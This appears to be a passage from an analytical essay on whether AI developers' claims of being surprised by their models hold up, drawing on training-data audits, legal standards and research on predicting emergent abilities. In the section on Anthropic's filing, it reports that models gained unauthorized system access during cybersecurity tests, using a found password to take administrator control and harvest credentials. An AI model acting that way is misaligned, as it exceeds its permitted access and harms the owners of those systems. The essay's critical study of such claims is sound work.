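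Zhang and colleagues' argument extends easily to claims of surprise, though they don't single them out. When an engineer describes being startled by a model, an advertisement starts to sound like testimony. The model seems to have acquired the ability by itself, and the account leaves out the people who chose the data, paid for the computers and designed the tests. The claim is also nearly impossible to refute, because outsiders can often rerun a benchmark but have no comparable way to check what somebody expected.

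Developing a major model costs billions of dollars and can attract billions more, so critics say people should read everything published with it as advertising, including alarming announcements. To customers, a warning that a model is dangerous also implies that it is powerful. If the company then withholds the model for safety reasons, as Anthropic did after announcing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, few outsiders can check the claim. Ortutay, an Associated Press technology reporter, wrote that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point". The State of AI similarly argues that for years Anthropic lost unusually little by talking about existential risk, because doing so set it apart from its competitors. If all this is right, the rate of false claims might be close to the 80% in the example, and a listener should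 barely change their beliefs.

### How well the criticism holds up

The release of GPT-3 is good evidence against the view that marketing created the astonishment over the model. OpenAI released it in 2020 by posting a paper, with no blog post or press campaign that day, and many of the first readers were disappointed. Its reputation came later, from people who tried it. But the example is of limited use for judging other claims of surprise. OpenAI announced a commercial service built on GPT-3 about two weeks after the paper, so it had some interest in sales even then, and AI companies have far more money at stake now.

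Another reply is that companies and their staff also say things that could hurt the company. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it was "less confident" in its risk assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. It has also admitted accidentally training against a model's written-out reasoning, an error outsiders would have struggled to find. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% while the company was preparing to sell shares.

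These statements count against the idea that everything an AI company publishes is promotion. They are weaker evidence about surprise, because Hubinger was describing a fear about future systems and the August report concerned the limits of a test. A reputation for candour also offsets some of the harm each admission does to the company. In its October report on unintended actions, for example, Anthropic stressed its commitment to transparency and described the real-world impact as minimal.

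Reports of small surprises are more reliable because they do little to help a company raise money. One example is Burda and Edwards's accidental discovery that a model had learned to add.

Developers who were surprised have the same motive to claim surprise as those who were not, so the motive is not evidence that a particular claim is false. Critics who dismiss a claim as hype have shown at most that it is uninformative. To show that it is false, they would need evidence of what the developer expected, such as a forecast or an old message.

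### What a false claim costs in different settings

A false claim of surprise in an interview carries very little risk. The interviewer seldom has records to check it against, and the speaker can later say they worded it loosely. If people do object, they usually dispute the ability rather than the surprise, as they did when a Google executive said on television that a model had unexpectedly learned Bengali.

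Launch posts get extra scrutiny inside the company because lawyers and press officers often read them before publication. American law forbids deceiving investors in any setting, including interviews. But under the main rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, a private plaintiff must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that it mattered to investors. A false claim of surprise would rarely meet that standard.

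Scientific papers put researchers' reputations at risk, but reviewers mostly check methods and scores, and few would ask for proof that a result was "surprising". Papers are still more useful than interviews, because researchers tend to explain in them why they were surprised. The GPT-2 team explained that it had removed non-English pages from the training text, so readers can judge whether surprise at the model's French was reasonable.

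False statements carry the heaviest penalty in a filing to sell shares. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue a company over a false or misleading statement of an important fact in its registration statement, generally without proving that it meant to deceive them. The courts impose this penalty only afterwards, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged the document's accuracy.

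A company's statements about its state of mind are harder to challenge than its statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A shareholder challenging a claim of surprise would therefore need evidence of what the company had expected.

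### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026, and the passages on model abilities that reporters quoted from it are mostly about the future. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quotes the company's warning that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage saying that AI could progress beyond the company's ability to evaluate new models, and that its ability to measure how well models are aligned "may decline". These passages warn that surprises could happen, but don't say that any particular ability had surprised anyone.

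Anthropic claimed foresight about dangerous weapons. It said its best models "have demonstrated, and future models are expected to demonstrate" abilities that could help people make such weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

Two weeks later Anthropic went further. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment of 10 November in which the company announced that it had reached this threshold. It based that conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had seen its current models do. A day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain. The amendment gives no probability,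 but it is a dated, public statement of what the company expected. If research does speed up that much, Anthropic will find it hard to claim surprise.

The warnings are less informative than the legal penalty suggests. The State of AI correctly notes that companies are liable for what they state in their risk factors. But a company can get into trouble for leaving a risk out and seldom does for putting one in, so its lawyers have good reason to include too many. Mills reports a count of 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The wording also doesn't show how likely a company thinks a risk is, because it can write that a disaster "could" happen whether it puts the chance at 1% or 50%.

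Readers also disagree about the tone. Mills calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of such offerings, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot" and tried to sound like a normal company. They are judging the filing by different standards. It is extreme compared with other companies' filings but mild compared with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, whereas the passage quoted from the filing attributes such concerns to people inside and outside the company and gives no number.

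Statements about the past are easier to check and more informative. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and changed system settings. The company also admitted that it had underestimated how much computing power it would need. This failed business forecast is the closest to an admission of surprise among the passages that reporters picked out.

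### Whether surprise is a defence in court

Surprise is of limited help to a defendant in a negligence case, because the general kind of harm usually has to be foreseeable, while the exact way it came about matters much less. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers in Edinburgh had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, it exploded, and he was badly burned. The House of Lords held the defendants liable because a burn was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. On that reasoning, a developer who knew that its model could help hackers would gain little by showing that one particular technique had surprised its staff. The defence would be stronger if the model had caused a kind of harm that nobody had considered.

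Under product liability law, a developer's surprise can be irrelevant. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it doesn't require an injured person to prove negligence. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1997, on the same defence in an older directive, that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. A rival's published safety tests could therefore defeat the defence even if the developer had never read them.

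Plaintiffs will often argue that the company knew of the danger all along. *Anthropic's IPO and AI's reckoning with scale* (2026) describes a Florida lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, which alleges that the company failed to warn users of danger and marketed ChatGPT as safe despite known risks. A company's warnings to investors can become evidence for such claims. Anthropic has told shareholders that it expects future models to be capable of helping people build chemical weapons. That warning protects it against shareholders' claims, but it would also help anyone injured by such a weapon, because Anthropic could hardly tell a court that nobody had foreseen the danger.

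## Checking whether the skill was in the training data

Some surprise claims are partly about the training data. When a developer says that a model picked up a skill without targeted training, a researcher can test this by searching the training text for examples of the skill, without needing to know what anyone remembers or stood to gain.

### How an audit works

A full audit has four steps:

1. State the skill narrowly enough to search for it. Writing Bengali, translating Bengali into English and answering questions in Bengali are different skills, and a dataset could hold plenty of examples of one and none of another.
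2. Search the training data for examples. Nobody can read hundreds of billions of words, so this means writing software that recognizes the skill.
3. Estimate how many examples there are, checking a sample by hand because the software makes mistakes. The number matters more than the percentage: 0.01% of a trillion tokens is still 100 million tokens.
4. If possible, train the model again without the examples and see whether it still has the skill.

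If the search finds no examples of the skill, that supports the developer's claim, but only as far as the search is reliable. If it finds some, the skill was in the training data, but there may have been too few examples to matter. Retraining the model without them helps to settle this. If the retrained model lacks the skill, the original learned it from those examples, and "it learned this by itself" means only that nobody put them there on purpose. If the retrained model still has the skill, it must have learned it from something else, such as related text or examples that the search missed.

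Outsiders can rarely check whether a skill was in the training data, because AI companies keep that data secret from competitors, and copyright lawsuits give them another reason to. OpenAI, for example, declined to describe in its GPT-4 report how it had built the dataset. There are exceptions, such as the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose full training data anyone can download. Otherwise, outsiders depend on whatever summary a company publishes. Google's summary for PaLM included a table of languages, which was enough to refute a claim made on national television.

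### Bengali on 60 Minutes

Pichai (2022), Google's chief executive, demonstrated PaLM at the company's developer conference in May. Google gave the model two sample questions in Bengali, each with an answer in both Bengali and English, and then asked new ones. PaLM correctly named the national song of Bangladesh, which Pichai called "not that surprising", since one would expect Bengali text to mention it. It also listed popular New York pizza toppings in Bengali. He was impressed that "PaLM has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English" and that nobody had explicitly taught it to translate.

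So Google's original claim was that PaLM had read Bengali but no translations of it. On 16 April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a much bigger claim. Three people spoke in the relevant passage, according to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*:

- The narrator (the correspondent Scott Pelley) said that some AI systems were teaching themselves unexpected skills. One Google program, he said, had adapted on its own to the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know".
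- James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, said that after a very small amount of prompting in Bengali "it can now translate all of Bengali".
- Pichai said that people in the field call one aspect of this a "black box", because they don't fully understand it. He didn't mention Bengali.

Later reports mixed these up. The Business Standard's *Google AI teaches itself Bangla* attributed Pelley's line to Pichai and said the program was Bard, Google's chatbot, though CBS told The Daily Beast that it was PaLM. The Daily Beast also criticized Pichai for not correcting the claim, but programmes usually record narration after the interviews, so he may not have heard the narration before the broadcast. Neither executive said on air that the ability had surprised him. Manyika's "we discovered" is a claim about when Google noticed it.

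Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's paper on PaLM lists Bengali among the training languages. BuzzFeed News quotes the paper's figure for Bengali as 0.026% of the training data, while The Daily Beast takes a count of roughly 194 million tokens from its datasheet. That count is 0.025% of the 780 billion tokens in PaLM's dataset, but it matches the 0.026% figure if the percentage excludes computer code, which made up 5% of the data, leaving 741 billion tokens.

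Either way, the training data contained a lot of Bengali, which refutes Pelley's version. Even at five tokens to a word, 194 million tokens would be about 39 million words, or nearly 400 novels of 100,000 words each. Mitchell argued that a model trained on Bengali will naturally produce Bengali when prompted in it, and that no AI could speak a language well without having had access to it.

Google replied that it had never claimed otherwise. Its spokesperson Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that the company had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate between them or to answer questions. He said PaLM had learned those skills "on its own". This narrower claim could be true even if Mitchell's figure is right, since 400 Bengali novels may contain no English translations.

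### Google's count of the translations

A month after the broadcast, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) reported an audit that tested the narrower claim. Cherry and Foster worked at Google, and the team had access to PaLM's training data.

The researchers began with software that labels the language of each token. They counted a passage (a whole document or a fragment of up to 2,048 tokens) as bilingual if it had a run of at least ten English tokens and a run of at least five in one of 44 other languages. About 1.4% of passages qualified. The researchers then read 100 of the English–French passages. Five were errors, 20 contained translations, and 20 had related content in both languages, such as a quotation and a paraphrase. The other 55 had no such connection. Some were conversations that switched languages, and others cited French book titles.

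To find the translations automatically, they used a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to sentences with the same meaning, even in different languages. They paired the closest matches and discarded suspicious pairs, such as those whose sentences differed greatly in length. They found at least one translated pair in 0.34% of passages, and more than 30 million pairs in all.

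The search found 43,046 Bengali translation pairs in 16,138 passages. Pichai's statement that PaLM had never seen parallel sentences was therefore wrong, unless nearly all of these matches were false. The tools probably do worse on Bengali than on French, but even if nine in ten matches were false, more than 4,000 real translations would remain. The search also missed some evidence, including translated words and phrases.

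The pairs were good enough to learn from, at least in French. Briakou and colleagues took 3.3 million French–English pairs from PaLM's data and trained an ordinary translation system only on them. It scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for the same system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset.

Nobody retrained PaLM itself. Instead, the team trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on a smaller sample of its text. The sample kept the overall shares of English, non-English, bilingual and translated text, but not necessarily the share of each language. The team then trained both sizes again after replacing the passages that contained translations, about 0.5% of the sample, with other bilingual text. Here are the average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English:

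| | With translations in the data | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, no examples in the prompt | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion parameters, five examples | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion parameters, no examples in the prompt | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion parameters, five examples | 30.4 | 27.4 |

The smaller model lost 40% to 59% of its score, but the larger one lost only 8% to 10%. If that trend continued, PaLM might have translated these languages nearly as well without any translations in its data, and Post's "on its own" would be closer to the truth than the 30 million pairs suggest. But two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and PaLM was almost 70 times larger than the bigger of them.

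The team also trained an 8-billion-parameter model after removing all the non-English text their tools could find. It still scored 17.3 with no examples in the prompt. The filters had presumably missed some foreign text, and related languages share many spellings. But the effect appeared only for languages in the Latin alphabet, so it doesn't help explain PaLM's Bengali. The experiment shows little about the group of less common languages that includes Bengali, because the small models could hardly translate them. Even the 8-billion-parameter model whose data included translations averaged only 6.6 BLEU into English with five examples in the prompt.

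Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked how anyone had tested Manyika's claim about "all of Bengali". The study partly answers her question with PaLM's scores for translating 1,012 Wikipedia sentences from English into Bengali. The scores use chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short runs of characters match a human translation. With a plain prompt, PaLM scored 27.8, and a third of its output wasn't in Bengali. When the prompt gave each language's name in that language, the score rose to 43.5. With five examples it rose to 47.2, and all of the output was in Bengali. Manyika was right that a little prompting helped a lot, but a test of about a thousand Wikipedia sentences can't show that PaLM could translate all of Bengali.

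### French in GPT-2's data

The GPT-2 team had handled a similar case better four years earlier. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* explains why the model's French was surprising and, in the next sentence, gives the amount of French in the training data. *60 Minutes* viewers would have had to find PaLM's datasheet to learn how much Bengali was in that model's training data.

To check their filter, the researchers ran a language detector over the remaining text and found 10 megabytes of French in the 40-gigabyte dataset, or about 1.7 million words at six bytes per word. French made up 0.025% of the dataset, almost the same share as Bengali in PaLM's data, but it was a far smaller amount of text. Earlier systems that learned to translate without paired sentences had typically used about 500 times as much French.

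The paper also prints some translations that survived the filter, which removed French pages but not English pages that quote French. In one, a speaker says "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and the English follows in brackets. The researchers didn't count these translations or train a model without them, so their audit was incomplete.

The GPT-2 researchers had good reason to expect some learning. They had chosen a wide range of web pages because such text contains natural demonstrations of many tasks, and they had speculated that a large enough model would learn from them. They were surprised by how much the model learned from so little French. The translation skill was modest. GPT-2's strong command of English helped when it translated into English, but it scored only 5 BLEU when translating into French, slightly worse than an earlier method that replaced each word with its equivalent from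 an automatically built dictionary.

### Italian and computer code in GPT-3

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research when it built GPT-3, later described several of the model's unexpected abilities at a conference. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes a news report of the talk. According to the report, the company found "unanticipated capabilities" while training the model, such as speaking Italian and coding in Python. After the release, the company learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript. The reporter was paraphrasing, so Amodei may have put it more carefully.

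It is hard to see why GPT-3's Italian was a surprise. According to OpenAI's published count, the model's training data contained about 1.2 billion words of Italian, which was 0.6% of the total and more than 20 times the share of Bengali in PaLM's data. The GPT-3 paper says the team deliberately included more text in other languages because the new model was so much bigger than GPT-2. Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, may have been surprised by the quality of the Italian, but he can hardly have been surprised that GPT-3 could use the language at all.

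Code is a better candidate. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on web pages, books and Wikipedia, with no separate collection of programs, but web pages include programming tutorials and forums where people post code. A 2021 New York Times article, excerpted in Futurist Gerd's *A.I. Can Now Write Its Own Computer Code*, reported that GPT-3's ability to program had surprised even its builders, and that it had apparently learned from programs posted online. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) likewise attributes the skill to training data that paired code with descriptions of what it should do. Both explanations are plausible, but neither source reports how many such examples the training data contained.

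The best evidence comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. Amodei co-authored this paper too. The researchers recall that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs from a description, and call this "rudimentary" but exciting because GPT-3 "was not explicitly trained for code generation".

The researchers then wrote 164 new programming problems by hand, because GitHub, the source of Codex's training data, already contained solutions to many existing ones. The GPT models without extra training on code solved essentially none of the new problems in one attempt. Codex, which OpenAI made by training the same kind of model on 159 gigabytes of Python, solved 28.8%. GPT-J, an outside group's model with 6 billion parameters, solved 11.4% after training on data that was 8% GitHub code.

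This resembles an audit's retraining step in reverse, adding examples instead of removing them. It suggests that GPT-3 was weak at programming because it was trained on relatively little code, and that more code was enough to make a model much better at programming. However, the largest GPT model in the comparison had 12 billion parameters, and the full GPT-3, with 175 billion, may have done better. No search of the training data could show when OpenAI's staff noticed the model's ability to create JavaScript websites.

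Developers can say a model was "not explicitly trained" for almost any skill. In *Language & Coding Creativity*, Murati (2022), then a senior executive at OpenAI, lists code and translation among the things GPT-3 can do even though the company "built [it] to do just one thing," which was to predict the next word. By her standard, such a model gains every skill without being trained for it, including writing grammatical English. The phrase is informative only if the developer also says roughly how many examples of the skill were in the training data.

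### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

Reinforcement learning makes an audit harder because the model produces much of its own training material. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A search of the original dataset won't show what the model learned from its own attempts. But researchers can check whether the base model, the version before reinforcement learning, already had the skill.

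In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained from its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base using only reinforcement learning. The company rewarded the model for correct final answers and for following a required layout, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. Its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, the researchers saw a version of the model stop partway through an algebra problem, write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and go back over its steps. They wrote that this was an aha moment for them too, and that the model had begun reflecting in this way spontaneously, without being explicitly taught to.

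In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving mathematics problems to several base models. DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced passages in which it checked or reconsidered its work, some containing the words "wait" and "aha", so reinforcement learning hadn't created the behaviour. This makes sense because the method can only reward what a model already does at least occasionally.

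They also found that on many problems, R1-Zero's answers that included reflection were no more accurate than its answers without it. DeepSeek had presented the growing length of the model's answers as a sign that it was learning to think for longer, but Liu and colleagues found another cause in the training method, which divided the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length. Each token of a 1,000-token mistake received a tenth of the penalty of each token in a 100-token mistake, so wrong answers could grow longer even when the extra text didn't improve them.

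The jump in accuracy was still real and very large, but DeepSeek's researchers mistook a habit that had become common for a new one. If they had first read a few hundred of the base model's answers, they might still have been impressed, but probably not by the model's use of the word "wait".

It is less clear where the base model got the habit. People often correct themselves in writing, for example on mathematics forums. When *Nature* published the R1 work in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which it said it hadn't included deliberately. As with PaLM's translations, developers can honestly say they didn't teach a model something even though its training data contained examples of it.

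### Why a skill in the data can still surprise its developers

Finding examples of a skill in the training data doesn't show that the developers expected the model to have it, because they may not have known the examples were there. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* reports Mitchell's suspicion that Google didn't understand how its system worked and had an incentive not to. This suspicion may be unfair to whoever compiled the datasheet, but it could well be correct about an executive interviewed on television.

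Even specialists may not know what is in their data. Briakou and colleagues found that the more text PaLM's dataset had in a language, the more translations it had, with a correlation of 0.94. Anyone who knew this could have guessed from the table of languages that the data included thousands of Bengali translations, but the researchers, who study translation, described the correlation as surprising.

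Developers can also know exactly what is in the data and still reasonably doubt that it is enough to teach the skill. Briakou and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model averaged a chrF score of 8.8 when translating from English into the less common languages, even with five examples in the prompt. The full PaLM averaged 47.4 on the same test. The smaller model had trained on less text, but translations made up about the same share of it. A developer who had counted every Bengali translation in the dataset but tested only the smaller model would have had good reason to expect very little from the large one.

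## Checking whether the capability could have been predicted

A capability was predictable if someone with the developer's information could have forecast it with reasonable confidence using a method available at the time, even if nobody did.

Suppose a team trains five small models, and extending a line through their scores accurately predicts the large model's score. If nobody fits that line, the large model's score will surprise the team, and they can truthfully say so. But it would be false to add that nobody could have predicted it, and a regulator could fairly ask why the team didn't fit the line.

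### How a backtest works

A backtest checks whether a method that uses only earlier information would have predicted a result that people now know. It goes like this:

1. Pick a result and a cutoff, for example the largest GPT-3's score on three-digit addition, using only what OpenAI had just before training that model. The cutoff can also be an amount of computing power.
2. Collect what the developer had at the cutoff, such as smaller models' scores, loss curves and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training).
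3. Choose a forecasting method and fix its settings without looking at the result.
4. Produce a forecast with a range. A range of 5% to 95% would nearly always be right and would help nobody.
5. Compare the forecast with the result, and with a crude rival such as "the same score as the last model".

Step 3 causes the most trouble because the researcher already knows the answer. Somebody who tries ten independent methods, each with a 20% chance of coming close by luck, has an 89% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.8^10). If they publish only that one, it will look as if the method could have predicted the result. Researchers usually guard against this by fitting the method on weaker models and testing it on stronger ones, but they can also look at the stronger models' scores and adjust the method until it works. Freezing the method and later testing it on models that don't exist yet is much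 safer, although that makes it a forecast rather than a backtest.

The choice in step 1 can also mislead. A researcher who tests only abilities that did appear won't find out how often the method predicts abilities that never appear. And if a method from 2024 succeeds, a developer in 2020 would still have had to invent it to make the same prediction.

### Scores that hide progress

Wei and colleagues inferred from their definition of emergence that nobody could predict emergent abilities "simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps in performance come from how researchers score the models' answers.

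Take a problem with a ten-digit answer. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average wrong digits per answer | Chance the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

When a model improves from 50% to 80% accuracy per digit, it eliminates three out of five errors, but its score on whole answers rises by only 11 points. Improving from 80% to 95% eliminates half as many errors but raises the score by 49 points. Someone who looks only at the whole-answer scores in the last column would think the model had suddenly learned arithmetic.

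Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scaling laws. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. Undoing the (natural) logarithm in the loss gives the model's probability for the correct token, p = exp(−L(N)). The chance of getting K tokens right in a row is then about p^K, which can shoot up, while the expected number of wrong tokens is about K(1 − p), which falls gradually. The formula treats errors as independent, which the paper admits is false.

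Small tests exaggerate jumps in capability. A model that gets half its digits right will get about one ten-digit answer in a thousand completely right. On a 100-question test, it has a 91% chance of scoring zero, the same score a model that knows no arithmetic would get.

The researchers tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they gave credit only for exact answers, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they rescored the same outputs by how many tokens needed changing, performance improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact answers.

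They found the same pattern in BIG-bench. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. In a hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, over 92% of the cases used one of two all-or-nothing metrics: whether the text exactly matched the answer, or whether the model's favourite multiple-choice option was correct. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped on several multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities were from the truth. The researchers also created apparent emergence in image-reconstruction networks that improved smoothly with size, by counting an image as a success only if its error fell below a cutoff.

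Some jumps may be due to chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 families of models, which makes some 88,000 combinations (the paper's figure is about a million). Among that many noisy curves, a few would probably jump even if nothing unusual had happened.

### Tasks that need every step right

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts the measurements but not the conclusion that emergence is only a mirage. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory), he compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump rises steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle goes from near zero to near 100% over a short period. The sudden change is real if people care about whether she clears the hurdle.

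Barak argues that many useful tasks are like this, because one bad step can ruin a long chain of reasoning. An AI agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 0.6% chance of finishing a 100-step job without a mistake. At 99% per step the chance is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%.

The result can still be predictable, because someone who can forecast p, the chance of getting each digit right, can raise it to the power of the number of digits. But this magnifies any error in the forecast. If a developer predicts that the next model will get between 93% and 97% of digits right, the implied chance of a correct ten-digit answer ranges from 48% to 74%.

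Barak's other, stronger objection is that for many real tasks, people may not know which smaller skills to measure, especially before anyone or anything has solved the task. Partial credit is easy to give in addition because everyone knows that the answer consists of digits. A company that wants to know whether its next model will find a new kind of software flaw may have no comparable partial results to score.

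More gradual metrics don't always smooth out the jump either. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) plotted scores based on the probability models gave to the correct answer on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and still saw emergence on both.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that language models can have emergent abilities and claim only that some reported ones appear to be mirages. Stanford HAI's publicity piece, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), went further. It told readers that they needn't worry about accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, and quoted Schaeffer as saying "we should be able to see it coming". Experiments on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions can't support that reassurance, and a smooth curve gives warning only to people who have chosen the right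 quantity to plot.

For old surprise claims, the dispute matters mostly when a developer says it was surprised because the capability appeared suddenly. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition, for example, jumped from 8% to 80% between the two largest models. If answers have four digits and errors are independent, those scores correspond to getting 53% and 95% of digits right, and the smaller models, which scored under 1%, could have been getting up to 32% right. OpenAI had all of these outputs, so its researchers could have counted correct digits and seen progress that the published scores barely showed.

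Developers who looked only at exact answers had every reason to be surprised by a capability. But the complete failure of smaller models is weak evidence that nobody could have predicted it until the developer says how strict the scoring was and how many questions the test contained. Outsiders often can't check this for themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues, for example, couldn't rerun their tests on PaLM or Gopher because Google and DeepMind had kept those models private.

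### Forecasting from weaker models

A better metric may reveal a trend, but somebody still has to extend it to a stronger model. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this without training any models. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard benchmarks and found that the scores mostly rise and fall together. A single number for each model, roughly its general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three numbers accounted for about 97%. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from those numbers to the score on a harder task:

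score ≈ σ(β·S + α)

Here S stands for the model's three ability numbers, β and α are constants fitted to the data, and σ is a function that turns any number into a number between 0 and 1.

In most tests, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more computing power than the smallest Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and checked its predictions on 30 models trained with more. They focused on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Curves fitted to models that did poorly on a task often predicted the point where stronger models would start doing well. Curves based only on computing power were much less accurate, probably because some developers get far more ability from the same computing power than others.

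The researchers also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and promised to check them later. By September they had tested the curves on 20 new models, including one from Meta with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions held up well. This makes it much less likely that they had chosen their method to fit results they already knew.

But the curve uses the stronger model's own scores on standard benchmarks as inputs. It can estimate how a model of a given general ability will do on Persian questions. To use it before training, a developer would first have to predict that general ability, which the paper separately relates to computing power within each model family. The results are therefore most relevant to abilities that people discover late, because a company that has run the usual benchmarks on a finished model can make a decent guess about many tests it hasn't run. The paper also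 reports predicting how well GPT-4 would act as an agent, but that test covered only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on another.

Even careful researchers have a lot of freedom in how they set up these tests, as the arithmetic tasks show. With the usual cutoff on computing power, so many of the weaker models were nearly perfect at arithmetic that predicting the stronger models' scores was trivial. Ruan and colleagues therefore lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value and removed a mathematics benchmark from the inputs. They deserve credit for making the test harder, but they could only have known to do so after seeing the scores.

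Snell and colleagues took on a harder problem, in which every available model is still guessing. Their solution was fine-tuning, i.e. extra training on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model starts to succeed at a higher loss than an ordinary one, so the ability appears in weaker models, and with more examples it appears in weaker models still. They describe performance as

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

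where L is the model's loss from its original training, B is the score from guessing, and A sets how fast the score rises once the loss falls below E. The point of emergence, E, depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

After fitting k, a and C to many fine-tuned models, the researchers extrapolate to the few examples that fit in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a model without fine-tuning should acquire the ability.

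They fitted the formula on checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and tested it on the 7-billion and 13-billion versions. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. It could predict emergence on MMLU from models trained with 4.3 times less computing power than the first model to show it. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 2.3 for CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. With weaker models than that, the predictions failed, and some were so far off that they would have been outside the range of the paper's chart. On GSM8K, one failure fell between two successes.

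A margin of 0.1 in loss also allows a large error in model size. The researchers used their method to forecast when models like Meta's Llama 2 would begin solving the problems in APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.16%. They predicted that this would happen at a loss 0.15 lower than that version's, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, an error of 0.1 in loss would mean misjudging the necessary size by a factor of two or three. They couldn't check the forecast because no larger Llama 2 existed.

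Larger models had already learned all four benchmarks in the main test, so the experiment can't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. The lead times are also short compared with the jumps in size between the models companies build. The two largest GPT-3 models, for example, differ in size by a factor of 13. Snell and colleagues note that their lead times fall far short of OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation for GPT-4, though OpenAI was predicting a skill that small models already had.

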